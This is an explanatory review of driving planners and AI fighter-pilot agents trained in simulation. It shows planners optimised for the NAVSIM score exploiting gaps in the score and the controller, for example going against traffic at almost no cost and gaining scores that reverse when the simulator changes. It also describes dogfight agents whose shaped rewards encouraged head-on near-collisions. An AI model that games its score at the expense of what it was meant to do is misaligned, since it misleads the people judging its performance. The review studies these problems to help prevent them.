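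More detailed rewards don't necessarily help. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a simple reward, covering goals, collisions and leaving the road, with one that added terms for comfort and lane position. It tested the policies trained on each reward among copies of themselves and among cars that follow fixed driving rules. The difference in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic was larger with the more detailed reward. The paper describes Gigaflow's random weights as a highly effective remedy, but notes that designers must then choose the range of weights instead of the weights themselves.

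### Tests outside the training simulator

None of these systems has a reported test on a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran Gigaflow's policy, without retraining, in CARLA and in two simulators built from recordings of real traffic, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best earlier results in all three. They say that their work was entirely in simulation and that claims about physical roads must wait for methods of transferring policies from simulation to the real world. *CaRL* reports results from CARLA and nuPlan.

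Rowe and colleagues adapted their image-based self-play policy to real camera pictures, then tested it in HUGSIM, which reconstructs recorded streets in photorealistic detail, and on NAVSIM-v2, another benchmark based on real recordings. In HUGSIM, the policy scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same network trained to copy human drivers. Its collisions were also slower, averaging 2.0 metres per second instead of 5.3. But the network trained on human driving did better in the hardest scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause a collision, because it tended to drive fast enough to outrun them, while the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck.

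When Sisask and colleagues moved their two policies to CARLA, the policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on a standard set of routes, while Gigaflow's scored 93. The reward accounts for only part of the difference, because the team's networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's maps. Early versions steered too much or too little to make meaningful progress in CARLA until the team randomly varied the strength of the steering and acceleration in training. The team still considers the collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic in Tartu. Their simulator also gives the car a perfect view of every nearby vehicle, including ones that a wall would hide.

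## Do gains on a driving benchmark survive a change of simulator?

The rewards in the 2021 audit came from separate research projects, whereas many newer driving systems are trained to raise their score on a shared public benchmark. Engineers first train a planner, a policy that outputs the car's path for the next few seconds, to imitate recorded human driving. They then train it further, using the benchmark score as the reward function. A higher score may reflect better driving, or only driving that suits the benchmark's simulator. In one 2026 experiment, changing how the simulator moved the car turned large gains in score into large losses.

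### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced what is now the main benchmark for planners that work from camera images. Its test set has about 12,000 scenes from recordings of real driving. In each scene, the planner gets one view of the road and outputs a four-second path that it cannot revise. A tracking controller then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to drive a simplified model of a car along that path. All other road users repeat their recorded movements.

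*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classifies this as open-loop evaluation because the planner never observes where its plan has taken the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the car moves, and the planner observes the new scene and plans again.

NAVSIM's formula is the PDM score, short for Predictive Driver Model:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC and DAC act as gates. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a crash at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfort limits,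 and 0 otherwise.

A plan that passes every check and covers 80% of the possible distance scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92. Failing only the comfort check would lower the score to 0.75, and failing only the time-to-collision check would lower it to 0.50. Hitting a barrier would halve the original score, and leaving the road would reduce it to zero.

The recorded human drivers average 0.948 and lose nearly all of the remaining score on progress, where they average 0.875. Their safety record is clean partly because Dauner and colleagues removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, and a driver who fails a gate or the time-to-collision check always scores below that. A planner can therefore beat the human average only by making more progress, apart from a small possible gain in comfort.

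Some planners now cover more ground than the human drivers. *Vault* (Xing, Ke and colleagues, 2026) runs NAVSIM's official scoring program during training, saves the planner's own paths that get full marks, and trains the planner to imitate them. The planner scores 0.946, almost level with the human drivers, and its progress is 0.929. The formula cannot show whether covering more ground is better driving, because the humans may have had good reasons to go slower.

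### Behaviour that the score misses

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared published planners before and after optimisation for such scores. They looked for changes in driving that barely affect the score, and found three causes.

The original PDM score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. Zhu and colleagues built 42 matched pairs of paths by shifting a normal path sideways while keeping its speeds the same. Both paths in a pair passed the gates, covered nearly the same distance and had identical time-to-collision and comfort scores. The shifted paths went against traffic for 8.80 metres on average, but their average score differed from that of the normal paths by only about 0.00002. If driving direction had been a gate, the shifted paths would have scored 0.797 lower.

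Optimising a score sometimes worsens behaviour that the score doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning raised the PDM score of the smaller version of the planner ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, while its score for driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. That fall is small, and both scores rose in another planner, NoRD.

A pass/fail threshold also hides changes that don't cross it. Planners failed NAVSIM's comfort check in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, so the check hardly distinguishes one plan from another. In nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator with a similar score, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the score of a planner called Plan-R1 from 0.855 to 0.889, but its average peak forward jerk also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 metres per second cubed. Both values are far below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13, so a passenger might barely notice the increase.

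A finer comfort scale also wouldn't have changed the order of the rescored planners. DiffusionDrive v2, a planner trained with reinforcement learning, kept at least 65% of its lead over its predecessor under each of the three graded scales tested.

The tracking controller also hides roughness in the plans, because it smooths them before the scoring program measures anything. In the smaller ReCogDrive model, reinforcement learning raised the peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's zigzag paths, they removed at least 70% of the jitter in heading, but the average score changed by less than 0.01.

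They do not regard this smoothing as a fault in itself. A jagged plan may do no harm if the car will always use such a controller. But the score then measures the planner and the controller together, and the planner may behave differently with another controller.

### The same planners with and without a controller

To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran five planners on 288 four-second scenes in WorldEngine, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images from wherever the car has gone. The planners made a new plan every half second. In one condition, NAVSIM's controller and car model tracked each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car at the position and speed planned for half a second later. The traffic, the scoring and each planner's first plan were the same in both.

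Reinforcement learning had produced the optimised versions of four planners: ReCogDrive in two sizes, Qwen-Drive and NoRD. The fifth, TOAD, leaves its network unchanged and searches for a high-scoring path each time it plans. These are the average PDM scores before and after optimisation, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Planner | Tracked by a controller | Change | Played back directly | Change |
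|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

Optimisation helped all five planners when a controller tracked their plans. Under playback, it made Qwen-Drive and both sizes of ReCogDrive much worse. With tracking, optimisation reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, but under playback it increased the number from 26 to 111. These differences are too large to be explained by chance variation between scenes, although the two sizes of ReCogDrive are closely related and so aren't fully independent cases.

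By default, WorldEngine uses playback and NAVSIM uses tracking. A team that kept these defaults would therefore have reached opposite conclusions in the two simulators about whether training had improved these three planners.

### Why replanning made the car speed up

Qwen-Drive's score differed greatly between tracking and playback when the planner kept making new plans from the positions and speeds that the simulator returned. When Zhu and colleagues held its first plan fixed for the full four seconds, switching from tracking to playback changed the optimised version's score by only −0.005, so a single bad plan does not explain the losses.

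Under playback, the change in the car's speed from one update to the next has two parts:

change in speed = change that the old plan intended + revision by the new plan

The revision is the new plan's speed for a given moment minus the old plan's speed for that same moment. Suppose a plan gives 7 metres per second after half a second and 6.5 after a full second. Playback sets the car's speed to 7. If the next plan then gives 8.7 for the moment when the old plan had 6.5, the revision is 2.2, and the car speeds up by −0.5 + 2.2 = 1.7 metres per second. The car can therefore keep accelerating even if every plan slows down after its first half second.

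Qwen-Drive behaved similarly. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the optimised version's plans slowed down between half a second and one second ahead. But in the main comparison, the optimised version's upward revision averaged 2.17 metres per second under playback and 0.58 under tracking. Before optimisation, the average revisions were slightly negative in both conditions. In one scene, the optimised version accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road at a junction. The unoptimised version stopped, then drove on towards the same junction, and was still on the road after 14 seconds.

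The controller may break this cycle by delivering only part of each requested jump in speed, so the next plan starts from a slower car. Zhu and colleagues think an explanation like this is possible, but they haven't isolated which part of the motion the controller would need to suppress.

### The gains that survived

NoRD and TOAD improved in both conditions, so training on a benchmark score does not always tie a planner to one way of moving the car. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving. Reinforcement learning raised its score on NAVSIM's standard test from 0.738 to 0.846 and improved its lane keeping, driving direction and smoothness. The share of its plans that passed both gates rose from 82% to 92%, while progress among the plans that passed hardly changed. Its plans became slightly slower and shorter, so the higher score did not come from driving faster. NoRD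 also started with the lowest score of the five, so it had more obvious mistakes to correct.

TOAD starts from DrivoR, a planner that Kirby, Boulch and colleagues trained with the standard PDM weights (*Driving on Registers*, 2026). TOAD generates many candidate paths, keeps those with the best predicted scores, and searches near them for better ones. It subtracts points for discomfort and for straying from DrivoR's proposals. On NAVSIM's standard test, which is open-loop, the search raised the score by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it clearly helped in WorldEngine under both tracking and playback.

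TOAD's penalties may matter, since on a harder set of NAVSIM scenes the paths it chose had a driving-direction score of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for paths found by ten rounds of search for the highest predicted score alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalties and NoRD's fixed set of paths might explain why these gains survived, but they did not test either feature separately. Staying close to human driving can't be a complete explanation, because Qwen-Drive was also rewarded in training for staying near the recorded human path.

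### Does playback show what a real car would do?

Both conditions are simulations, and playback is the less realistic one because it moves the car along the planned trajectory even when the tyres, engine and steering could not follow it. A real car needs a controller to turn the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The losses under playback are therefore weak evidence that these planners would drive badly on a road.

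The gains under tracking are not strong evidence that the planners would drive well, either. NAVSIM's car model is a simplification, and the planners had trained on scores computed with the same controller and model. The test scenes were also short, had traffic that did not react to the car, and came from a set chosen because another planner had failed on it. The experiment does show that a higher score can depend on how the simulator carries out a plan. Tracking and playback form an exploitable pair, as defined earlier for errors in physics, because they rank the same two versions of a planner in opposite orders.

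Differences between more realistic controllers can also affect results. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, a production driver-assistance system, to AlpaSim, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. AlpaSim's controller follows positions and doesn't penalize steering. When a plan required more braking than the car could deliver, the controller steered instead, and the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes. The team added rules to convert each plan into speeds that the controller could follow.

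*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity in Odyssey, another simulator that reconstructs real streets. Replacing Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's halved the number of turns the paper's planner completed. The swap was tested with only one planner and one training run, but neither controller was as artificial as playback.

### Broader scores and repaired rewards

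NAVSIM's maintainers have already closed the wrong-way loophole. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version with gates for driving direction and traffic lights. The new version also scores lane keeping and checks comfort in more ways, including whether successive plans agree. It ignores a violation if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, since the label may be wrong or the manoeuvre justified.

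The second version also tests each planner in two stages. After the usual four-second plan, the planner plans again from images rendered in advance at positions near where the human driver ended up. Scores from the positions closest to the end of the first plan count most, and the program multiplies the scores from the two stages. This gives planners some credit for recovering from errors, without a full closed-loop simulation. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage.

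Zhu and colleagues used this version to recheck the gains of the four planners trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in score on the same 450 difficult scenes, first using the original formula, then applying the broader formula to the same plans, and finally running the full two-stage test with new plans:

| Planner | Original formula | Broader formula | Two-stage test |
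|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.105 | +0.077 | −0.008 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.079 | +0.060 | −0.008 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.063 | +0.062 | +0.003 |
| NoRD | +0.152 | +0.145 | +0.079 |

Adding terms to the formula removed only part of the gains. The two-stage test removed all of the gains for the three planners that had also got worse under playback, but NoRD kept about half of its gain. ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive lost most on the comparison between successive plans, which is consistent with the unstable replanning in WorldEngine. Rendered images may explain some of the change, because the two-stage test uses them even for the original scenes.

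Xing and colleagues trained a separate planner on the broader score itself and report 0.883 under the original scoring program and 0.912 under a corrected one. They point out that this 0.029 difference comes from the change in scoring, not from better driving. The difference is larger than some reported gains from new training methods.

Engineers can also leave a benchmark unchanged and train on a repaired version. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a Waymo benchmark that compares each plan with up to three paths that people have rated. The standard score checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a planner could swerve in between without losing points. It also uses whichever rated path gives the plan the most points, so a planner could learn to aim for the easiest one.

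For training, Lu and colleagues checked the plan at every second from 1 to 5. They also replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

score at one checkpoint = Σ (weight of path × its human rating × closeness to path)

The weights depend only on the human ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving towards a particular path. The planner's standard score rose from about 7.7 to 8.2 on 100 driving sequences it had not trained on. That shows a repaired reward can still raise the standard score, but much of the improvement may come from the method's main idea, making the planner try a wider range of manoeuvres. Lu and colleagues also used the score on these sequences to choose which version of the planner to report, so 8.2 is probably a little high. The test was open-loop, so it cannot show whether the gain would last when the planner replans repeatedly.

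### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The two benchmarks ranked the planners similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In a separate set of seven planners, closed-loop scores had no significant relationship with an older open-loop measure, the distance between a plan and the human driver's path.

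Eight planners are too few to settle the question, and the agreement between the benchmarks depends partly on the weakest ones. The same three planners came last on both, in the same order. Among the other five, the rank correlation is only 0.6. SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision, road-keeping and time-to-collision scores on NAVSIM and came third overall, but it came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, because Bench2Drive penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. Progress was the best single predictor of the closed-loop score, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation for collision avoidance was only 0.45, partly because all eight planners avoided nearly all collisions on NAVSIM.

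A high correlation across planners is compatible with the reversals Zhu and colleagues found. Well-designed planners may do better on both benchmarks, while training any one planner further on the open-loop score makes its closed-loop driving worse. Dauner and colleagues gave a similar warning when they introduced NAVSIM and encouraged developers to use closed-loop simulators alongside it.

Further open-loop training has worsened closed-loop driving in one study and improved it in another. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that open-loop training raised the AutoVLA planner's rate of hitting pedestrians in closed-loop tests from 0.356 to 0.749. Closed-loop training then cut it to 0.123. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), training a model on its weakest open-loop skills raised its closed-loop score from 0.9 to 8.0, although it had never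 trained on the closed-loop task. Because that model's initial score was very low, it may have lacked basic skills that any sensible training would improve.

A planner can make a good single plan for a turn at a junction and still fail to complete the turn in closed loop. The *LaWanle* benchmark takes 269 turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators: AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. Four published planners made successful plans for 86–95% of the turns on NAVSIM, even under a strict rule. In closed loop, they completed 9–68% of the turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the planner and the simulator.

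NAVSIM's original test starts every plan from a position that a human driver had reached, so the planner never has to correct its own earlier mistakes. In AlpaSim and HUGSIM, researchers tested three planners on turns that the planners could otherwise complete, but rotated the car 4 degrees in one direction at the entrance to the junction. The planners then failed between about a fifth and a third of the turns, depending on the planner. Rotating the car the other way caused no failures, and moving it 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

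Closed-loop testing can also favour planners that suit one simulator. For five of the planners in the study, developers had used one of the three simulators for training or for reported results. Those planners completed an average of 64% of turns on the simulator their developers had used, but only 36% on the other two.

Closed-loop training produced gains that carried over to other simulators. The researchers started with openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for turns at junctions, and trained it first on human driving and then on situations it reached by its own driving in AlpaSim. The share of turns it completed in AlpaSim rose from 19% to 76%. With no training in the other two simulators, it rose from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM. Many of the Odyssey scenes came from drives that the training data also covered, but the researchers found no measurable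 advantage on those scenes. They then tried to improve the model further by pushing the car off course during training and teaching it to recover. The model learned to correct the pushes, but in all three simulators it completed no more ordinary turns than a version trained for just as long without them.

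## What happened when AI fighter pilots moved from simulator to aircraft?

US military researchers have moved policies trained in simulation into a full-size fighter jet, unlike the self-play driving policies, which have no reported tests on real cars. The public part of this work began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final in August 2020. The contest led into DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), whose agents first flew a modified F-16 in December 2022. The flights are good evidence that such agents can fly a real jet safely under supervision. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the agents fight as well in a real jet as in simulation, because officials have withheld the results.

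### A dogfight with a cone for a gun

An agent from Heron Systems, a small company, won the eight-team contest and then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot identified only by his call sign, Banger. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes his defeat to the agent's aggressive and precise manoeuvres, which he couldn't match.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator for DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials around JSBSim, an open-source model of how an aircraft responds to its controls. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator from the point of view of Lockheed Martin's team, which came second. The simulator gave each agent the position, velocity and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise.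 The agent could adjust its throttle and control surfaces up to 50 times per simulated second.

An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and within 1 degree of the direction in which the opponent's nose pointed. With d as the distance in feet,

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate is therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. There were no bullets and no trigger. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, explained in *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article on the final, that this meant the agent did not have to learn when to fire, for which training data are very sparse.

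Heron trained its agent for about five weeks, through billions of dogfights against 102 other agents with different rewards and flying styles. Bell said the agent adjusted its controls only about 10 times a second, and he credited this smoother flying for its ability to hold the cone on a target. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, reports that the agent beat Banger mostly with quick kills at the merge, when the two aircraft first meet. Banger survived the merge only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn.

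Some faults were easy to see in the simulator. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had flown below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive fights. The simulator scored each of these as a loss, so the team noticed the problem and trained the agents to avoid it. When Banger tried to draw the agent down to that altitude in the last fight, the agent stayed above it.

### Limits that the simulator left out

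Perfect knowledge of the opponent's position makes precise aiming much easier. At 1,000 feet, 1 degree spans about 17 feet, so an error of that size in the measured position could put the cone off target. Banger's virtual-reality display was meant to give him the same information as the agent, but he had to aim with human reflexes. On the other hand, he sat in a chair and didn't have to endure the forces of hard turns.

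The simulator also omitted two rules that Air Force pilots must follow in training. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail, which rules out head-on shots. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who then managed ACE, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely" these limits. Banger said the habits he built by following such rules left him uncomfortable with positions that the agent was free to exploit.

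Accounts differ on whether the agent stayed within the airframe's structural limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reported in 2020 that it turned no harder than a real F-16 could. But in the magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who later managed ACE, said that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Both accounts may be right, since an aircraft can usually bear less load while rolling than in a steady turn. Without structural rules, nothing discourages an agent from overloading the airframe, just as nothing discouraged the ball-throwing robot from straining its arm. ACE's engineers added these rules before the live flights.

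Javorsek doubted that the 5–0 result would carry over to real aircraft. He told The Next Web that some of the agents' behaviour was peculiar and that they might have been using "some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, though he did not identify one. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," he said in Pressman (2020), *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*.

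Pope and colleagues found that running the same network on a different type of graphics processor could turn some of their agent's wins into losses, although the agent wasn't exploiting the effect. The network's outputs changed by only about 0.000001, but these differences grew over thousands of control adjustments. The team suspected rounding, so they cut the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two to keep results consistent.

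### Was the head-on attack a fault?

Banger did not regard the agent's head-on shots as cheating. The training rules protect pilots practising against each other and would not apply in real combat. He told Aviation Week that if he had an autonomous aircraft in a fight against a single enemy, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot", meaning a shot from near the front.

Whether the attack reveals a reward gap therefore depends on what the designers want. An agent that trains with human pilots has to follow the rules, so a score that ignores them is wrong. For an uncrewed aircraft in combat, rewarding the shot may be right, but the simulator could still be wrong about whether it would hit with real sensors and a real gun.

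Banger's approval of the shot also doesn't show that passing so close is acceptable. As Pope and colleagues describe it, only gun damage and the altitude limit could decide a fight, so a near miss carried no penalty. An air force that wants the shot may still object to risking a collision that would destroy the aircraft.

### How one reward term encouraged head-on attacks

Lockheed Martin's agent shows how such a preference can enter a reward. The contest's reward counted only damage to the opponent, which an agent early in training almost never inflicts, so Pope and colleagues added reward shaping. They trained three policies and a fourth, the selector, which chose among them 10 times a second. One policy tried to stay behind the opponent, in what pilots call the control zone. The other two, the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, concentrated on getting shots.

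Write θ for the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, divided by 180, so that θ is 0 when the agent points straight at its opponent. The policies then received roughly these rewards for position at each step:

control zone: 1 − θ when behind the opponent, −1 when in front of it

shooters: −θ^(4/9), wherever the agent is

At medium range, the control-zone policy and the conservative shooter also gained 3 for having the opponent in their sights and lost 3 for being in the opponent's. The aggressive shooter's version of this reward gave more weight to close range. All three policies lost up to 4 for flying too low, and half of that penalty already applied at 1,300 feet, safely above the limit.

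These are approximate totals per step at a distance of 2,000 feet and a safe altitude, leaving out a small term for closing speed. Two of the printed equations have signs that contradict the paper's explanation of them, so the figures follow the explanation:

| Situation | Control zone | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent and on target | 4 | 3 |
| Head-on and on target, opponent's aim off by 5 degrees | 2 | 3 |
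| Head-on, both on target | −1 | 0 |

The control-zone policy scores higher when it gets behind its opponent. The conservative shooter scores the same from in front or behind as long as the opponent's aim is slightly off, so spending time getting behind doesn't raise its score. Pope and colleagues report that both shooters learned to attack from all directions, including head-on.

No term in any of the three rewards discouraged a near-collision in a head-on pass. The control-zone reward penalized the agent for getting closer than about 800 feet, but only from behind, to stop it from overshooting. The shooters' rewards had no such penalty, although their bonus for a shot shrank below about 1,000 feet.

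The team had refined these rewards by trial and error. Experts, including a former pilot, watched a few recorded fights, and the engineers adjusted the formulas until they were satisfied. The experts could see the head-on attacks, but those attacks won fights in this contest. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". They trained the organisers' own best agents through self-play and gradually harder tasks, which can make shaping unnecessary.

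### Into the air

DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones before moving to full-size aircraft, but skipped the drones once the X-62A became available. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it and it can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron said that going straight to the X-62A saved a year or more.

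The agents still had to pass several stages before take-off. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes a progression from software simulation to hardware-in-the-loop simulation and then to live flight. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the agent runs on or through real aircraft equipment while a computer simulates the flight. This can reveal delays and faulty connections that a software test misses, but the aerodynamics are still simulated.

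The first flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights, shared between ACE and a second programme for longer-range combat. The opponents were simulated. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. DARPA did not say what the differences were or how large they were.

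The most specific public example comes from Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021 and developed some of the agents that flew the X-62A. The company writes in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". On early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added that limit to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety.

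Shield AI presents this as a mismatch between simulation and reality, but the remedy changed what the agent was allowed or encouraged to do rather than correcting the simulated physics. The fast approach may have worked badly in real flight, or it may have worked as the simulator predicted but been unacceptable to the pilots. The company has published no measurements that would distinguish the two. Lockheed Martin's 2020 reward already included a milder version of this remedy, giving its control-zone policy almost no reward for closing speed within 1,000 feet.

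Engineers changed the software throughout the campaign. The Air Force statement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports over 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical code across 21 flights. Defense News (2024) adds that engineers sometimes loaded new software while the jet was flying. The total is a poor measure of the sim-to-real gap because it doesn't separate corrections from new features, but it does show that the agents that fought in September 2023 had benefited from months of real flight data.

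### The 2023 dogfights

In September 2023 the X-62A, flown by AI agents, flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first such tests in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents. They could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

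The conditions differed from the 2020 contest in several ways:

| | 2020 contest | X-62A dogfights |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Simulated | Real |
| Minimum altitude | 1,000 feet | 10,000 feet |
| Minimum separation | None | 1,000 feet |
| Information about the opponent | Exact, from the simulator | Sent by the opposing aircraft |
| Rules to protect the airframe | None, according to Hefron | Added before the flights |

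The altitude and separation figures are from Shield AI, which lists them as limits that would stop an exercise. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* says the aircraft also had "safety trips", software that keeps the jet within a permitted range of manoeuvres and helps it avoid other aircraft and the ground. According to a DARPA video quoted in the article, there were no violations of the training rules.

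This is an improvement on the 2020 contest, in which both sides routinely broke the rules. But the agents and the safety software produced the good record together, much as a planner and its tracking controller together produce a NAVSIM score. We can't tell whether the agents had learned to keep their distance without knowing how often the safety software intervened.

Officials have not released the results of the fights. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, declined to give a win–loss record for "national security" reasons. Hefron told reporters that asking who won misses much of the tests' purpose, which was to show that a team can test such agents safely. The public evidence does support the claim that a team can do this. A win rate would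 be hard to interpret anyway, because some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage.

Shield AI says it expected agents to kill their opponent in more than 90% of fights they began on the offensive, and to die in fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive. These thresholds helped to decide whether an agent was ready to fly. The company gives no matching figures from the air, which one would need to measure the sim-to-real gap. One of its founders told The War Zone that its AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements, but did not say against whom or whether the engagements were simulated.

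### Real air, simulated senses

The flights tested the agents' handling of a real aircraft much more than their ability to find an opponent. Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that the agent on the X-62A received its data from the adversary, not from sensors. It therefore had near-perfect information, as agents did in the 2020 contest. An opponent's state takes fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second that a computer must first interpret. Search notes that radar warning receivers can raise false alarms, radars can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared cameras can lose a target that has too little contrast with the sky.

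An enemy would not transmit its own position, so an agent that needs this data could not fight a real opponent. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced a step towards removing this dependence. An infrared search-and-track pod on the X-62A followed a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent. Over eight flights, the agent flew 27 intercepts, manoeuvring into a tactical position each time. This account comes from the developer and includes no figures for accuracy or failed attempts, and an intercept is simpler than a close dogfight.

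### Have Remy

A 2025 project called Have Remy focused on the transfer from simulation to flight. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, to train agents to dodge missiles. The best public description is in Aerospace America, which interviewed two Air Force participants and a Lockheed Martin manager.

1. Engineers trained dozens of agents in simple simulators with randomised conditions (domain randomisation).
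2. The best agents advanced to a medium-fidelity simulator and then to a high-fidelity one. At the last level, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly.
3. At least five agents went on to about half a dozen real flights in the autumn.
4. In the air, the crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and handed over control. They took it back when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

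Simple simulators can run the billions of training missions that Lockheed Martin reports, while detailed ones are practical only for a few promising agents. The later levels also help correct for simulation optimisation bias, since their errors partly differ from the simple simulator's. However, the method discards any agent that scores badly at the first level, even if it would have flown the real jet well, and it can't reveal an error that every level shares.

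First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said he hoped that real conditions would fall within the range of the randomised ones. Muratore and colleagues had to assume the same of their laboratory robots. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points (separate planned trials) and "robust sim-to-real transfer". The three participants agreed that the method had worked, but none of them has published the data behind this judgement, such as the difference between simulated and real flight paths or the number of missiles avoided. They told Aerospace America that avoiding every missile was not the aim and was impossible in some scenarios.

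Most manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but some did not. To turn left, a pilot would bank left and pull the nose up into the turn. On one occasion the agent instead banked right and pushed the nose down, which also turned the aircraft left but lifted the crew out of their seats under negative g. Wang called one of the flights "extremely nauseating".

The published accounts don't reveal whether the agent had flown the same manoeuvre in simulation. If it had, the behaviour transferred faithfully, and any fault lies in a reward that didn't account for the people on board. Otherwise, something about the real aircraft changed the agent's behaviour. The manoeuvre might also be fine for a drone. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that Skunk Works sees uses for the software in uncrewed aircraft and as an aid to pilots. These two uses may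 need different rewards.

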